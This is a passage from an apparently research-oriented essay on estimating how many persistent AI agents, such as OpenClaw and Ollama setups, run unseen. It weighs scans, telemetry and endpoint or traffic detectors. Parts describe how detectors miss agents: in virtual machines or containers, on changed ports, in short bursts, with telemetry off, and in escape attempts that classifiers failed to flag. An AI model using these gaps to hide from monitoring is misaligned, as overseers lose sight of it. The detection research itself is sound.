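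The larger number has spread anyway. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), an academic paper on classifying agents, cites the VentureBeat article. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* lists an even higher total, 605,904, on a page that also promotes a commercial service for running agents.

CyberDesserts compares its count of 63,070 with an earlier SecurityScorecard figure of 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks. The lower figure could instead come from counting fewer ports. If 47% of instances were on the main default port, as in Hunt.io's data, then 135,000 instances across all ports would include about 63,900 on that port, which is close to the CyberDesserts count. The match may be a coincidence, since the calculation depends on SecurityScorecard having counted all ports and on owners' choice of ports not having changed since early February. Even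 so, the two figures are not good evidence that owners had secured their machines.

Some OpenClaw instances are decoys as well. Cruz quotes researchers who set one up on the default port and saw the first probes within minutes. Neither Cruz nor Censys describes a correction like the one that halved the Ollama count.

The most recent figure is from October. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports Censys data showing that exposed AI-related infrastructure of all kinds grew 63% in nine months. ClawBeat's machine-written summary of that article (2026), published under the same title, puts the number of exposed OpenClaw control panels at more than 54,000.

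| Date in 2026 | Named in | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | over 30,000 | all distinct instances over 13 days, main default port |
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | pages with either of the two older names |
| February 3 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 17,590 | pages with any of the three names, all ports |
| February 3 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 6,801 to 8,260 | other fingerprints, two default ports |
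| February | Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | instances, on 28,663 addresses |
| March 24 | VentureBeat | almost 500,000 | live Censys search, terms unpublished |
| March 31 | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | instances confirmed since the previous day, four ports |
| October | ClawBeat | over 54,000 | control panels in Censys data |

### Exposed machines are not a random sample

Even a perfect count of exposed machines would be a poor guide to unexposed ones, because the two groups probably differ.

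When someone installs OpenClaw, the setup program asks where OpenClaw should accept connections. The main choices Cruz lists are the same computer only, every network the computer is on, or a private network run through a service called Tailscale. An owner who wants to reach the control page from a phone may choose every network. On a home computer, this usually exposes the page only to other devices in the house, because the router blocks unexpected connections from outside. On a rented server with a public address, the same choice can put the page on the open internet.

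OpenClaw then shows a security error to anyone who opens the page from elsewhere. The two most common workarounds Cruz observed were switching off a security check and putting a relay program in front of OpenClaw that makes outside connections look local. Agents therefore often become exposed because their owners choose to run them on a server and then use a workaround. More careful owners can reach their agents through a private tunnel, which leaves nothing for a scan to find. According to Censys, many reportedly do this through the network company Cloudflare, but no authoritative figures exist.

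The networks that exposed machines use fit this account. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* reports that 98.6% of exposed OpenClaw instances run on cloud or hosting infrastructure. The percentage comes from a sample of 2,500 addresses, of which 20 belonged to internet service providers and 16 to business connections. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* doesn't explain how its researchers chose the sample, so the decimal place suggests more precision than the data can support. The general finding is still plausible, since about half of the instances that CyberDesserts counted were on the clouds of three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

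Exposed Ollama hosts run on a more mixed set of networks. One SentinelLABS classification put 56% of them on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers. A broader one put 32% on the largest clouds and another 32% on telecom and residential networks. Between 16% and 19% fit no category, depending on the method. The share in people's homes is therefore uncertain, but almost certainly much larger than for OpenClaw.

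Hardware probably explains much of the difference. OpenClaw needs little computing power when a provider runs the model, and Cruz mentions people trying it on $5 servers. A server that cheap is very unlikely to have enough memory for a model like Qwen3.8 27B, so most exposed OpenClaw instances probably send their prompts to a provider. The exposed Ollama hosts run models on their own hardware, but many may have no agent. Neither set of scans counts machines that have both a framework and a local model.

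The models may differ as well. About 87% of the running models that Censys found on exposed Ollama hosts in 2025 were smaller than 10 gigabytes, while most of the home models that score best in late 2026 are larger. Someone who bought a graphics card to run a persistent agent may have little in common with someone who left a small chat model open on a rented server.

These differences also affect the exposure fraction, which is an average over groups whose fractions may differ widely. Suppose a scan finds 17,500 exposed OpenClaw instances, and 98.6% of them are on hosting networks, as in the Hunt.io sample. Then 17,255 are on hosting networks and 245 are elsewhere, mostly in homes and offices. The fractions in the next table are again illustrative.

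| Group | Exposed | Exposure fraction (illustrative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting networks | 17,255 | 10% | 172,550 |
| Homes and offices | 245 | 0.1% | 245,000 |
| Both | 17,500 | 4.2% | 417,550 |

The 245 instances in homes and offices are 1.4% of what the scan found but account for more than half of the estimated total. If the exposed fraction for that group were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, its estimate would double to 490,000. The 245 figure is itself extrapolated from only 36 addresses. Applying the 10% measured on rented servers to all 17,500 instances would give a total of 175,000 and miss nearly every home computer.

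The fraction can also change over time. As CyberDesserts points out, an owner who closes OpenClaw's port disappears from the count but may still be running OpenClaw. If a security warning led half the owners of exposed machines to close the port, the exposed count would halve while the number of agents stayed the same. Dividing the new count by the old fraction would then wrongly show the number of agents halving. Similarly, the 63% rise in exposed AI infrastructure could mean that more people are running such software, that a larger share of them are leaving it open, or both.

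### The floor that scans provide

The number of exposed machines running a program is a minimum for the total number running it, provided the count leaves out decoys, duplicates and machines that have gone offline. For Ollama, the Censys investigation of September 2025 supports a minimum of about 10,600 hosts, or about 1,500 counting only those that answered a question. For OpenClaw, the best documented recent count is 63,070, because CyberDesserts published its search and limited it to fresh results, but an unknown number of decoys would have to be subtracted.

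Scans also miss some exposed machines, which makes their count less complete but safer as a lower bound. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys finds 98% of services on the ten most popular ports, but only 62% across all ports. Censys also has no comprehensive scan of IPv6, the newer and far larger system of internet addresses.

Scans set a lower bound of zero on the number of agents on unexposed machines, because the results would look the same if no such machines existed. Statistical methods that use repeated sightings have the same limit, because they can estimate only the number of machines that a scan had some chance of finding.

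To estimate the total from the exposed count, someone would have to measure the exposure fraction independently, for instance by checking how many machines in a sample with the software can be reached from outside. The sample would need to cover the same program as the scan, at about the same time, and use the same unit of counting. It would also need to include enough home computers to estimate their exposure fraction separately.

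## Scaling up from installations that report themselves

Many programs contact their makers while they run, including programs on home computers that no internet scan can reach. The makers can count these reports and scale up the count to estimate the total number of installations.

### The reporting fraction

Suppose R installations of a program report themselves, and they are a share r of all installations. Then

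total = R ÷ r

and the number of silent installations is R × (1 − r) ÷ r. The share r is the reporting fraction. Like the exposure fraction, it has to come from outside the count, because the reports contain no information about installations that never sent one. Someone could measure it in a sample of computers by checking both for the program and for its reports.

Reporting fractions can be much higher than exposure fractions, because some programs report unless the owner turns reporting off. A high fraction allows a fairly good estimate of the total number of installations, but not of the number that don't report. The table shows what 100,000 reporting installations would imply under several illustrative fractions.

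| Reporting fraction (illustrative) | Total | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 105,263 | 5,263 |
| 90% | 111,111 | 11,111 |
| 50% | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 25% | 400,000 | 300,000 |

If 90% of installations report themselves and an analyst assumes 95%, the estimated total is about 5% too low, but the estimate of silent installations, which include all the hidden agents, is less than half the real number.

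### Home Assistant's factor of four

Home Assistant is free software that runs lights, heating and other household devices from a computer in the home. It attracts people who want to keep their data to themselves, so its users may resemble the owners of local agents. Its usage statistics cover only installations whose owners opt in. In August 2026, it listed 661,006 active installations and estimated that less than a quarter of its users opt in, so the total would be more than about 2.6 million (661,006 ÷ 0.25).

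The count of reporting installations is well founded. According to Home Assistant's *Analytics*, each participating installation sends its data 15 minutes after it starts and every 24 hours after that, with a unique identifier that keeps the server from counting it twice. The server deletes an entry after 60 days without an update, so "active" means that the installation reported in the past 60 days. The count therefore includes some installations that their owners have recently abandoned.

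The estimate that a fourth of installations report themselves has much less support. The *Annual Report 2025* of the Open Home Foundation, the Swiss nonprofit that owns Home Assistant, gives a total of more than 2 million installations, or 2.28 million in the president's message. According to a footnote, the 2.28 million comes from the same statistics, with "an estimated 4x multiplier", so it isn't independent support for the total of 2.6 million some months later. Dividing it by four gives back about 570,000 reporting installations. The foundation also reports growth of 28% in 2025. If it calculated that from the same data, a rise in the share of owners who opt in would have looked like growth too.

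The multiplier dates to at least 2021, when Home Assistant's *100,000 installations in analytics!* put total installations at four to five times the number that had opted in. The post gives no method for this estimate, and its author admits that the developers don't know the total.

The fraction has probably changed since then. Home Assistant introduced the statistics in April 2021 and asked new users during setup whether they wanted to take part, but it never prompted existing users inside the program. The overall share that opts in should therefore have risen as newer users came to outnumber older ones, unless the newer users were less willing to take part. If 10% of older users and 35% of newer ones opt in, the reporting fraction rises from 25% to 32.5% as newer users grow from 60% to 90% of the total. For 661,006 reports, that rise lowers the estimated number of installations from about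 2.64 million to about 2.03 million.

Home Assistant can measure a fraction exactly when its own database holds both the numerator and the denominator. For example, owners who opt in to reporting can separately agree to share the names of their integrations, the modules that connect Home Assistant to other devices and services. In one undated snapshot, 373,291 of 473,805 reporting installations (78.79%) shared usage statistics of this kind. Home Assistant can't measure the share of all owners who opt in to reporting this way, because the denominator includes people who send nothing.

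One of the integrations connects Home Assistant to Ollama. If 10,000 installations reported it, an invented number, scaling up would take two steps:

10,000 ÷ 0.7879 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 50,800

This would estimate how many homes have set up the integration, which is a poor stand-in for the number of persistent agents. According to Home Assistant's *Ollama*, the integration offers two functions, and neither is active until the owner adds it. A conversation agent answers when someone speaks or types to it, and can switch devices on and off if the owner allows this. An AI task lets an automation request data from the model, such as a description of a camera image. The automation may run on a schedule, but the owner has fixed its steps in advance, so the model does not choose actions in a loop. A scheduled automation could also send instructions to a conversation agent that controls devices, which would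 be closer to a persistent agent, but no one could tell this from the integration's name alone. The count would also miss an OpenClaw agent on the same computer.

### Counting without identifiers

OpenClaw's daily update check has no identifier like Home Assistant's. A single day's records still roughly match the number of installations running that day, but the number running over a month is much less clear. A hundred thousand records a day could come from 100,000 installations that run every day, or from a million that each run on three days out of thirty. In OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks* (August 2026), the developers accept that they cannot follow an installation over time and consider the privacy worth it.

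They have since designed a separate count that could distinguish the two cases. When the server answers an update check, it can include the number of the current day. The installation then sends one more request, containing only that day and the gap, from 1 to 31 days, since its last report. As OpenClaw describes the design, the server stores only the number of reports for each combination of day and gap.

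These three numbers are enough to count distinct installations over any window of up to 31 days. Number the days of the window from 1 to D. If an installation reports on day d with a gap of at least d, its previous report came before day 1, so this is its first report in the window. Every installation that reports during the window has exactly one first report in it. The number of distinct installations is therefore

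reports on day 1 with gap ≥ 1
+ reports on day 2 with gap ≥ 2
+ … + reports on day D with gap ≥ D

Consider three installations over three days. A runs every day, B runs every other day, and C is new and runs only on day 2.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | gap 1 | gap 1 | gap 1 |
| B | gap 2 | no report | gap 2 |
| C | no report | gap 31 | no report |
| Reports that count | 2 | 1 | 0 |

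The server has only tallies, such as one report on day 1 with a gap of 1, which can't be used to match reports to installations. Both reports on day 1 count. On day 2 only C's report counts, because its gap is at least 2, and on day 3 neither counts, because both gaps are below 3. The server received six reports, two each day, but the sum is three, the correct answer.

The same tallies would also give an upper limit on the number of installations that run continuously. An installation that is always on reports a gap of 1 every day, so the limit is the lowest daily number of gap-1 reports. In the example that number is one, for A. This would come closer to counting persistent agents than anything Home Assistant publishes, though a gateway can run all month with no scheduled work. The limit would be slightly imprecise because a running gateway adds a small random delay to its 24-hour wait,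 so it occasionally skips a calendar day.

C has no previous report, so the example assumes that OpenClaw codes a first report as 31. OpenClaw's overview of the design gives the range of gaps but not the code for a first report. If the code were 1, C's report on day 2 would not count, and the sum would be two. The formula would then miss every new installation except those that first reported on day 1.

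Lost reports are another weakness, because OpenClaw's design has no retries. Suppose A marks day 1 as reported but the request never arrives. A's reports on days 2 and 3 still have a gap of 1, so neither counts, and A is missing from the total even though the server received both.

The count had not begun by late November 2026. OpenClaw's overview listed the database connection it needs as missing from the live service, and starting collection required separate authorization. Once collection starts, owners who run `openclaw telemetry off` or set `DO_NOT_TRACK` will stop the count request but not the daily update check. OpenClaw could compare the two to measure what fraction of installations report. For illustration, if the server received 50,000 update checks in a day from versions that support the count, but only 45,000 count requests, then about 90% of those installations took part. The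 comparison would still leave out every installation with update checks turned off, including all the hidden ones.

### How Fedora and Tor count

Fedora, a free operating system based on Linux, has faced the same problem with many more machines. Its developers used to count the internet addresses that contacted its update servers. Fedora's *DNF Better Counting* (2019) explains that this count could be too low when machines shared an address and too high when a machine's address changed. In *F30 System-Wide Change*, the proposal for a new counting method, a developer noted that the count for Fedora 29 was already 40% above the previous version's peak and called the numbers "too good to be true".

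The new method, called countme, arrived with Fedora 32 in 2020. Once a week, DNF, the program that installs and updates Fedora's software, adds a flag to one of its requests to each official software repository. The week starts on Monday for all machines, so the number of flagged requests to a repository in a week estimates the number of machines using it. The flag also places the machine in one of four age groups: in its first week, up to a month old, up to six months old, or older.

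Each request has a one-in-four chance of containing the countme flag until the machine has sent it that week, according to Fedora's *mirrors-countme*, the documentation for the original counting scripts. A machine that checks for updates every six hours has about a 68% chance of being counted on the first day (1 − 0.75⁴) and a chance above 99.9% by the end of the week. A machine that makes only one request all week has a 25% chance. Countme therefore finds nearly all machines that are always on but misses many that people rarely use, so it would suit a count of persistent agents.

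The Tor Project has less information about its users than Fedora does. Tor is a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' servers, called relays. The software regularly requests an updated list of relays, and the Tor Project estimates the number of users from these requests. According to Tor Project's *Reproducible Metrics*, the formula is

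users = reported requests ÷ reporting fraction ÷ 10

The reporting fraction here refers to relays, since not every relay reports how many requests it answered. The Tor Project can calculate this fraction because it has a public list of running relays. In the simplest case, the fraction is the product of two shares. The first is the share of all relay hours for which relays reported the traffic they sent in answer to such requests. The second is the share of that traffic that came from relays that also reported the number of requests. If the shares were 90% and 95%, the fraction would be 85.5%. The Tor Project discards days on which the fraction is below 10% or above 110%.

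The Tor Project assumes that the average user makes 10 requests a day. Software that stays connected all day makes about 15, and the project chose a lower number because many people connect for less time. An undated table in Tor Project's *Users* lists 1,368,850 daily users in the United States, 20.62% of the total, which implies about 6.6 million users worldwide and 66 million requests a day. If everyone stayed connected all day, the same number of requests would come from about 4.4 million users.

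The true average could be much lower than 10 daily requests per user. Tor Project's *Assess methodology for modern privcount Tor user counts* compares about 2 million daily users under the usual method with closer to 8 million in research published in 2018. Two million users making 10 requests each would produce 20 million requests, and so would 8 million users making 2.5 each. At a rate of 15 requests per 24 hours online, 2.5 requests correspond to about four hours. Both figures could therefore fit the same traffic. The Tor Project treats its figure as an average number of simultaneous users and does not intend it to count everyone who connected during the day.

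| System | How it avoids double counting | Period covered | Does the user have a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant | a unique identifier | past 60 days | yes, off by default |
| OpenClaw (planned) | the gap since the last report | any window up to 31 days | yes, on unless turned off |
| Fedora | one flagged request a week | one week | yes, on by default |
| Tor Project | an assumed 10 requests per user | average over one day | no, the software needs the list |

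Tor has an advantage that no agent framework shares. People can't use it without obtaining a list of relays, so those who care most about privacy make the same requests as everyone else. OpenClaw, by contrast, works without update checks.

### Where the multiplier fails

Containers can make one installation look like many. A container is a packaged copy of a program that runs separately from the rest of the computer, and people often delete and recreate it. If an owner recreates an OpenClaw container every day without keeping its data folder, each new copy has no record of earlier reports. Under OpenClaw's planned count, with first reports coded as 31, the agent would count as 31 installations in 31 days. A thousand such agents would add 30,000 installations that do not exist. Programs that create a random identifier at setup have the same problem.

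Fedora's age groups partly solve this problem, because containers that last less than a week always fall in the youngest group, which an analyst can leave out. This excludes real installations only during their first week. Fedora's *Node counting* warns that even building a container with DNF can trigger the count unless the builder turns it off. OpenClaw's planned count has no age groups, and an ordinary container would not normally set the `CI` variable that turns the count off.

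Blocked requests cause the opposite error, making a survey of owners' settings overstate the reporting fraction. A company firewall or a home ad blocker can stop update checks even if the owner hasn't changed any settings. Suppose 95% of owners leave reporting on, but filters block the checks from a tenth of those installations. The real fraction is then 85.5%, so 100,000 reports would mean about 17,000 silent installations, more than three times the 5,263 estimated from the survey. An organisation can also direct OpenClaw's checks to its own server, a feature provided for testing and self-hosting.

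Forks, modified copies of a program that other people release, may report to someone else or to nobody. DenchClaw, which appears to build on OpenClaw, gives each installation a random identifier and sends its usage data to a separate analytics service. If a fork keeps OpenClaw's update check and adds its own reporting, adding the two makers' counts would count it twice. If its developers remove the update check, OpenClaw's count would exclude it. An estimate therefore needs to specify whether "OpenClaw" includes forks, and the reporting fraction has to use the same definition.

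The most serious problem for estimating hidden agents is that people who run models locally may be less willing to report than people who use providers. The next table uses illustrative numbers. Provider users report 80% of the time and local users 20%, so the average across all installations is 70%.

| Model | Real installations | Reporting fraction | Reports | Reports ÷ 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
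| From a provider | 100,000 | 80% | 80,000 | 114,286 |
| Local | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 5,714 |
| Both | 120,000 | 70% | 84,000 | 120,000 |

The estimated total is exactly right, but the estimate for local models is less than a third of the real number. The error is worse for silent installations with local models, where the calculation gives 1,714 and the real number is 16,000. An analyst who checked only the total against outside evidence would miss this error.

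To estimate the number of local agents accurately from these reports, someone would have to measure the reporting fraction separately for local users. The reports would also have to show which installations use local models. OpenClaw's update check doesn't show this, and its optional statistics come only from people who chose to share them. Those people may be especially unrepresentative of owners who run models locally for privacy.

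Some installations can never report, for example because they run offline or the owner has removed the reporting code. If the sample used to measure the fraction that reports contains only machines that could have reported, the total obtained with the multiplier covers just those machines. An analyst can include the rest only by finding them another way or by assuming that they resemble the ones that report.

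Qubes OS, an operating system for people with strong security needs, provides an example of such an assumption. Its developers count the distinct internet addresses that contact their update servers each month. This doesn't work for users who connect through Tor, because many of them share the same addresses. Qubes OS's *Statistics* explains that the developers instead assume that Tor users make about as many requests each as everyone else. To use invented numbers, if 40,000 ordinary users made a million requests, or 25 each, then 200,000 requests through Tor would imply 8,000 Tor users. The assumption could easily be wrong, since people who update through Tor may be unusual in other ways. The estimate also leaves out users who have configured their systems to bypass the service where Qubes counts requests. This method can't count OpenClaw agents with update checks turned off, because they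 send their makers no requests.

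## Looking inside networks and sampled computers

An agent that sends no reports and can't be reached from the internet won't appear in its makers' records or in an internet scan, but someone who examines its computer can still find it. Researchers could ask the owners of randomly chosen computers for permission to look, then use what they find to estimate how many such agents exist.

### What a sample could measure

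On each computer, the researchers would look for an agent framework and check whether the agent runs on a schedule. They would read its settings to learn where the model runs. OpenClaw records this in a file that Gruber and Hilgert identified. They would also watch for update checks and try to connect to the framework from outside. These checks would measure prevalence (the share of all computers that have a hidden agent) and the exposure and reporting fractions.

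Suppose researchers examine 50,000 home computers and find OpenClaw on 50. The counts in the table are invented. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which come from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples.

| Finding | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw installed | 50 of 50,000 | 0.1% of computers (0.07% to 0.13%) |
| Sends update checks | 40 of 50 | reporting fraction of 80% (66% to 90%) |
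| Reachable from the internet | 0 of 50 | exposure fraction below about 6% |
| Hidden agent | 5 of 50,000 | 0.01% of computers (0.003% to 0.023%) |

In a billion computers, the last row would mean about 100,000 hidden agents, with a range from about 32,000 to 233,000.

The exposure fraction is the hardest of these to measure in homes. If it were 0.1%, researchers would need to sample about 10 million computers to find about 10,000 OpenClaw installations, ten of them exposed. With a sample that large, they could estimate the total directly, without the fraction. The fraction would be easier to measure on rented servers, where exposure is probably more common, but that would require a separate sample of hosting companies' customers. Once researchers had measured the fraction, they could update their estimate of the total with each new scan, as long as owners' habits stayed the same.

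Researchers could also sample households and record the traffic that passes through each router. This would cover every connected device, including computers that can't run the researchers' software, but it would show less about each one because most of the traffic is encrypted.

### Detecting agents on a Windows computer

Examining thousands of computers by hand would be slow, so a large sample would need a program that finds agents automatically. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built and tested one, Agent Detector, for companies that want to find unapproved agents on their Windows laptops. Every hour, it lists the running programs, their connections, the installed software and certain settings, and compares them with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 addresses of AI services. Each scan takes about a sixth of a second. The program does not read prompts or conversations.

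The catalogue can't include a script that someone wrote at home, so Agent Detector also has general rules. One rule marks a program as a probable agent if it is connected to a model and has started a command shell, which runs typed commands.

Canale and Soulis tested it on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads. Most of the synthetic agents were short scripts that contacted a real AI service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell. They never received a response from a model, but their connections and processes resembled those of a working agent. The AI components were AI software without a full agent, such as a script that called a model but had no tools. The benign workloads included ordinary programming jobs, such as installing packages.

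In each test, Canale and Soulis gave the programs 8 seconds to settle and then observed them for 24 seconds, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. They ran the whole set of tests five times with an ordinary user's permissions and five times as an administrator, and compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors. The table shows what each detector flagged in most of the five runs with ordinary permissions.

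| Detector | Agents (of 12) | Components (of 3) | Benign workloads (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scripting program with a secure web connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any program with a secure web connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Agent Detector would probably do worse on other people's computers. Two of the 12 agents turned up in only three of the five runs, and when run as administrator, the program found 11 in most runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected it after earlier versions failed some of these same tests. Even if they hadn't, finding all 12 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. They have not yet used the program to measure how common agents are, and propose a field study as the next step.

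### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The two detectors that relied on behaviour each flagged four benign workloads. Three of these were what Canale and Soulis call behavioural twins, copies of the agent scripts in which the AI service was replaced by one with no AI. For example, one agent was a Python script that contacted Anthropic and sent commands to a shell. Its twin behaved the same way at the same intervals, except that it contacted a public index of Python packages instead of Anthropic.

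Canale and Soulis describe what a detector can observe about a program as a pair (β, ι). β is its behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and ι is the identity of the software and of the services it contacts. If an agent a and an ordinary program b have the same β, then any detector f that uses only β must give

f(a) = f(b)

If two programs behave identically, a detector either flags both or misses both. Real programs rarely do, and a detector that measured behaviour in more detail might tell them apart, for instance by the way a model's answer arrives in small pieces. But simple rules also fail on common software. On the test laptop, the broader of the two rules flagged the code editor VS Code and the Windows file manager.

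Agent Detector avoids this problem by identifying the service that a program contacts. This is harder with local inference, because there is no outside AI service to identify. One of the 12 test agents used a stand-in for a local model on port 11434, Ollama's default. Agent Detector found that agent in all five runs, but the behavioural rules never did, because they required an outside connection. However, Agent Detector recognises local models only by their usual ports and the names of known software components. An owner who changed the port and used an unfamiliar component could avoid detection. A program that used Ollama to label photos and opened a shell to move them could also be mistaken for an agent.

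OpenClaw was not in the catalogue, so only the general rules could have found it. *Detecting Shadow AI* covers only company-managed Windows laptops, so a Linux computer in someone's spare room would need a different version of the program.

An agent inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs within a real one) can be invisible to a detector outside it. Canale and Soulis ran one agent in WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows, and all four detectors missed it every time. They did not test containers or other virtual machines but expect the same result, because the Windows lists that Agent Detector reads do not include the processes and connections inside them.

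This could hide many OpenClaw agents, since careful owners have good reason to isolate them. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), OpenClaw can also run individual tool calls in a Docker container while the rest of the program runs outside it. A detector might then find OpenClaw's main process but miss the shell that would mark it as a probable agent. Researchers could ask a sample of consenting owners about their containers and virtual machines and run a detector inside each one.

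### Why one scan can miss an agent

Most of the synthetic agents kept their connections open all the time, which made them easy to find. Real agents often work in short bursts, which Canale and Soulis imitated with an agent that called a model every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds after each call, and opened a shell only briefly. They scanned it 40 times at random intervals. It had an open connection during 18 of the scans, and Agent Detector reported it in 15 of the 40 (38%). Only four scans found both the connection and the shell.

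A scan records what is happening at one moment, so its chance of finding such an agent is roughly the share of time the agent is connected. The invoice agent from the spare room would be harder to catch. If each half-hourly run took two minutes, it would be active 6.7% of the time. With 24 scans at random times, the chance of catching it at least once would be

1 − (1 − 0.067)²⁴ ≈ 81%

Scans at exact hourly intervals could do much worse. If the agent started on the hour and half-hour and the scan always came ten minutes later, every scan would miss it. Canale and Soulis had this problem in their main test. The timing of the scans, rather than their permissions, explains why the intermittent agent turned up in three of the five ordinary runs and none of the administrator runs.

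A scan has a better chance of finding the local model's server, which may keep its port open between runs. Finding the server would prove only that the owner has software for running models. OpenClaw's log of scheduled runs would be better evidence of a persistent agent, and researchers could read it at any time.

Agent Detector can also miss agents that use a provider. For many providers, it identifies a connection from Windows' temporary list of recently looked-up domain names. When Canale and Soulis kept connections to four such providers open, Agent Detector could not identify any of them after 295 seconds. A survey based on hourly scans might therefore miss many of these agents but still find local model servers, and so overstate the share of agents that run models locally.

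### What encrypted traffic can show

Traffic analysis infers what a program is doing from the size, timing and direction of its data packets, without decrypting them. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier called AgentPrint to recognise 50 online agents in this way. Its F1 score was 0.866. The score combines two measures:

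F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. F1 is high only when both are high. For example, a precision of 100% and a recall of 50% give an F1 of only 0.67. Zhang and colleagues calculated F1 for each of the 50 agents and averaged the results.

AgentPrint would not work on an agent that runs locally, because Zhang and colleagues studied traffic between users and agents on companies' servers, and local inference produces no such traffic. The same limit applies to *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), which covers 60,000 exchanges, all with models on cloud services.

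That leaves the traffic from the agent's tools, such as web searches, page visits and Telegram messages. The best evidence on how much this traffic reveals comes from Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*. They recorded 3,114 runs of agents that used remote models for five kinds of work, including answering questions, operating applications and carrying out cyberattacks. They removed the model calls from the recordings and trained eight classifiers to identify the kind of work from the remaining traffic. The classifiers were right 39% to 63% of the time, on average about four percentage points less often than with all the traffic. Always guessing the most common kind of work would have been right about 33% of the time.

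Tool traffic therefore contains some information about what an agent is doing. But every recording in ANT came from an agent, so the test can't show whether a classifier could tell an agent from a person browsing or from an automatic backup.

Some harmful work may be easier to recognise. In a separate test with all the traffic included, four of the classifiers detected nearly every attack on a website but missed every run in which agents wrote malicious code or tried to escape a restricted environment. Attacking a website produces unusual traffic, while writing malicious code looks much like ordinary programming. An internet provider might likewise find it easier to notice a hidden agent if it attacks other computers.

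Even a good classifier would be unreliable for counting rare agents. Suppose an internet provider serves a million homes, 100 of which have a hidden agent, and its classifier finds 87% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the other homes. It would flag 87 homes with an agent and about 10,000 without one. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and the provider could not look inside the homes to check.

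### What websites can recognise

A website gets more detail about its visitors than an internet provider does. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a site with seven test pages and sent six web agents to it 30 times each. The agents were AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirty people also used the site, and three traditional web crawlers, which follow links automatically, made 30 visits each.

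The site recorded the timing of requests, how each visitor set up an encrypted connection, and the headers, which are technical details sent with each request. It also recorded mouse movements, key presses and scrolling. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on each kind of data.

| Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Timing | 85.7% |
| Encryption setup | 76.7% |
| Headers | 82.0% |
| Mouse, keyboard and page behaviour | 100% |
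| All four | 100% |

The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which did not run the script that recorded behaviour. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost identical connections and headers, but the classifier could tell them apart by how they moved the mouse and typed. Skyvern filled in forms without pressing any keys.

The perfect score applies to known agents on one site with unusual test pages. Kang and colleagues did not test the classifier on new versions of the agents. All 30 people used the researchers' laptop, so some of the connection data may have identified that laptop instead of human visitors in general.

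The classifier also identified the agent program, not where its model ran. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all used the same OpenAI model in the test. If an owner switched Browser Use to Qwen3.8 running at home, its headers would probably stay the same, so the website's operator could recognise the program without knowing that its model ran locally.

Agents that run on the owner's computer are harder to recognise than cloud agents. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,383 visits to test websites by people, older automation tools and six web agents, including OpenClaw. Their classifier was right 80.6% of the time when it used only the internet address and encryption setup. It identified all the cloud agents but confused tools that ran on the same computers, because these shared an internet address and often an ordinary Chrome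 browser. Adding browser details such as screen size and permissions raised the accuracy to 99.3%.

"Local" in that test describes where the browser ran. OpenClaw used Anthropic's models, so correctly identifying it would not have shown that it belonged to the hidden population. A large website could use these methods to count some of the agents that visit it, but it would miss those that never do. The invoice agent, for example, might visit only a few payees' websites.

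### What company networks reveal

Some companies already inspect their employees' web traffic. The security firm Netskope published figures from a subset of its customers for February to May 2025, before OpenClaw existed. It found that 34% of these organisations used LLM interfaces, a category of programs for running or connecting to models that includes Ollama and LM Studio. Ollama was the most popular by a large margin, so perhaps close to a third of the organisations had someone using it.

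That does not mean that a third of their computers had Ollama. An organisation counts if a single employee uses it. If every organisation had n computers, and each computer independently had a chance p of having one of these programs, then the share of organisations with at least one would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 34% gives very different values of p for different sizes of organisation.

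| Computers per organisation (illustrative) | Share of computers with a program |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41%, or 1 in 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.042%, or 1 in 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.0042%, or 1 in 24,000 |

The true share could be higher, because people who use these programs tend to work at the same organisations. One engineering company might have hundreds of these users while most organisations have none. The share of users can also be much smaller than the share of organisations. Netskope found that people downloaded files from Hugging Face in 67% of organisations, but on average they made up only 0.3% of users.

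Netskope also found that 5.5% of organisations had people running agents built with popular frameworks on their own computers. The models for those agents could have been running elsewhere, including on a provider's servers. Netskope advises customers to find these programs by the names they include in their web requests. This method can detect Ollama when it contacts the internet, perhaps to download a model, but not when it answers a prompt on the same computer.

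Ollama may be more or less common on home computers than on office computers. An employer can forbid Ollama or supply an approved alternative, and many office laptops can't run a good model. Homes have more gaming graphics cards and fewer rules, but many home computer owners have never heard of Ollama. Netskope's figures can't show which difference matters more.

### When a sample finds no agents

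Hidden agents may be so rare that a sample contains none. If a share p of all computers has one, the chance that a random sample of n computers includes none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

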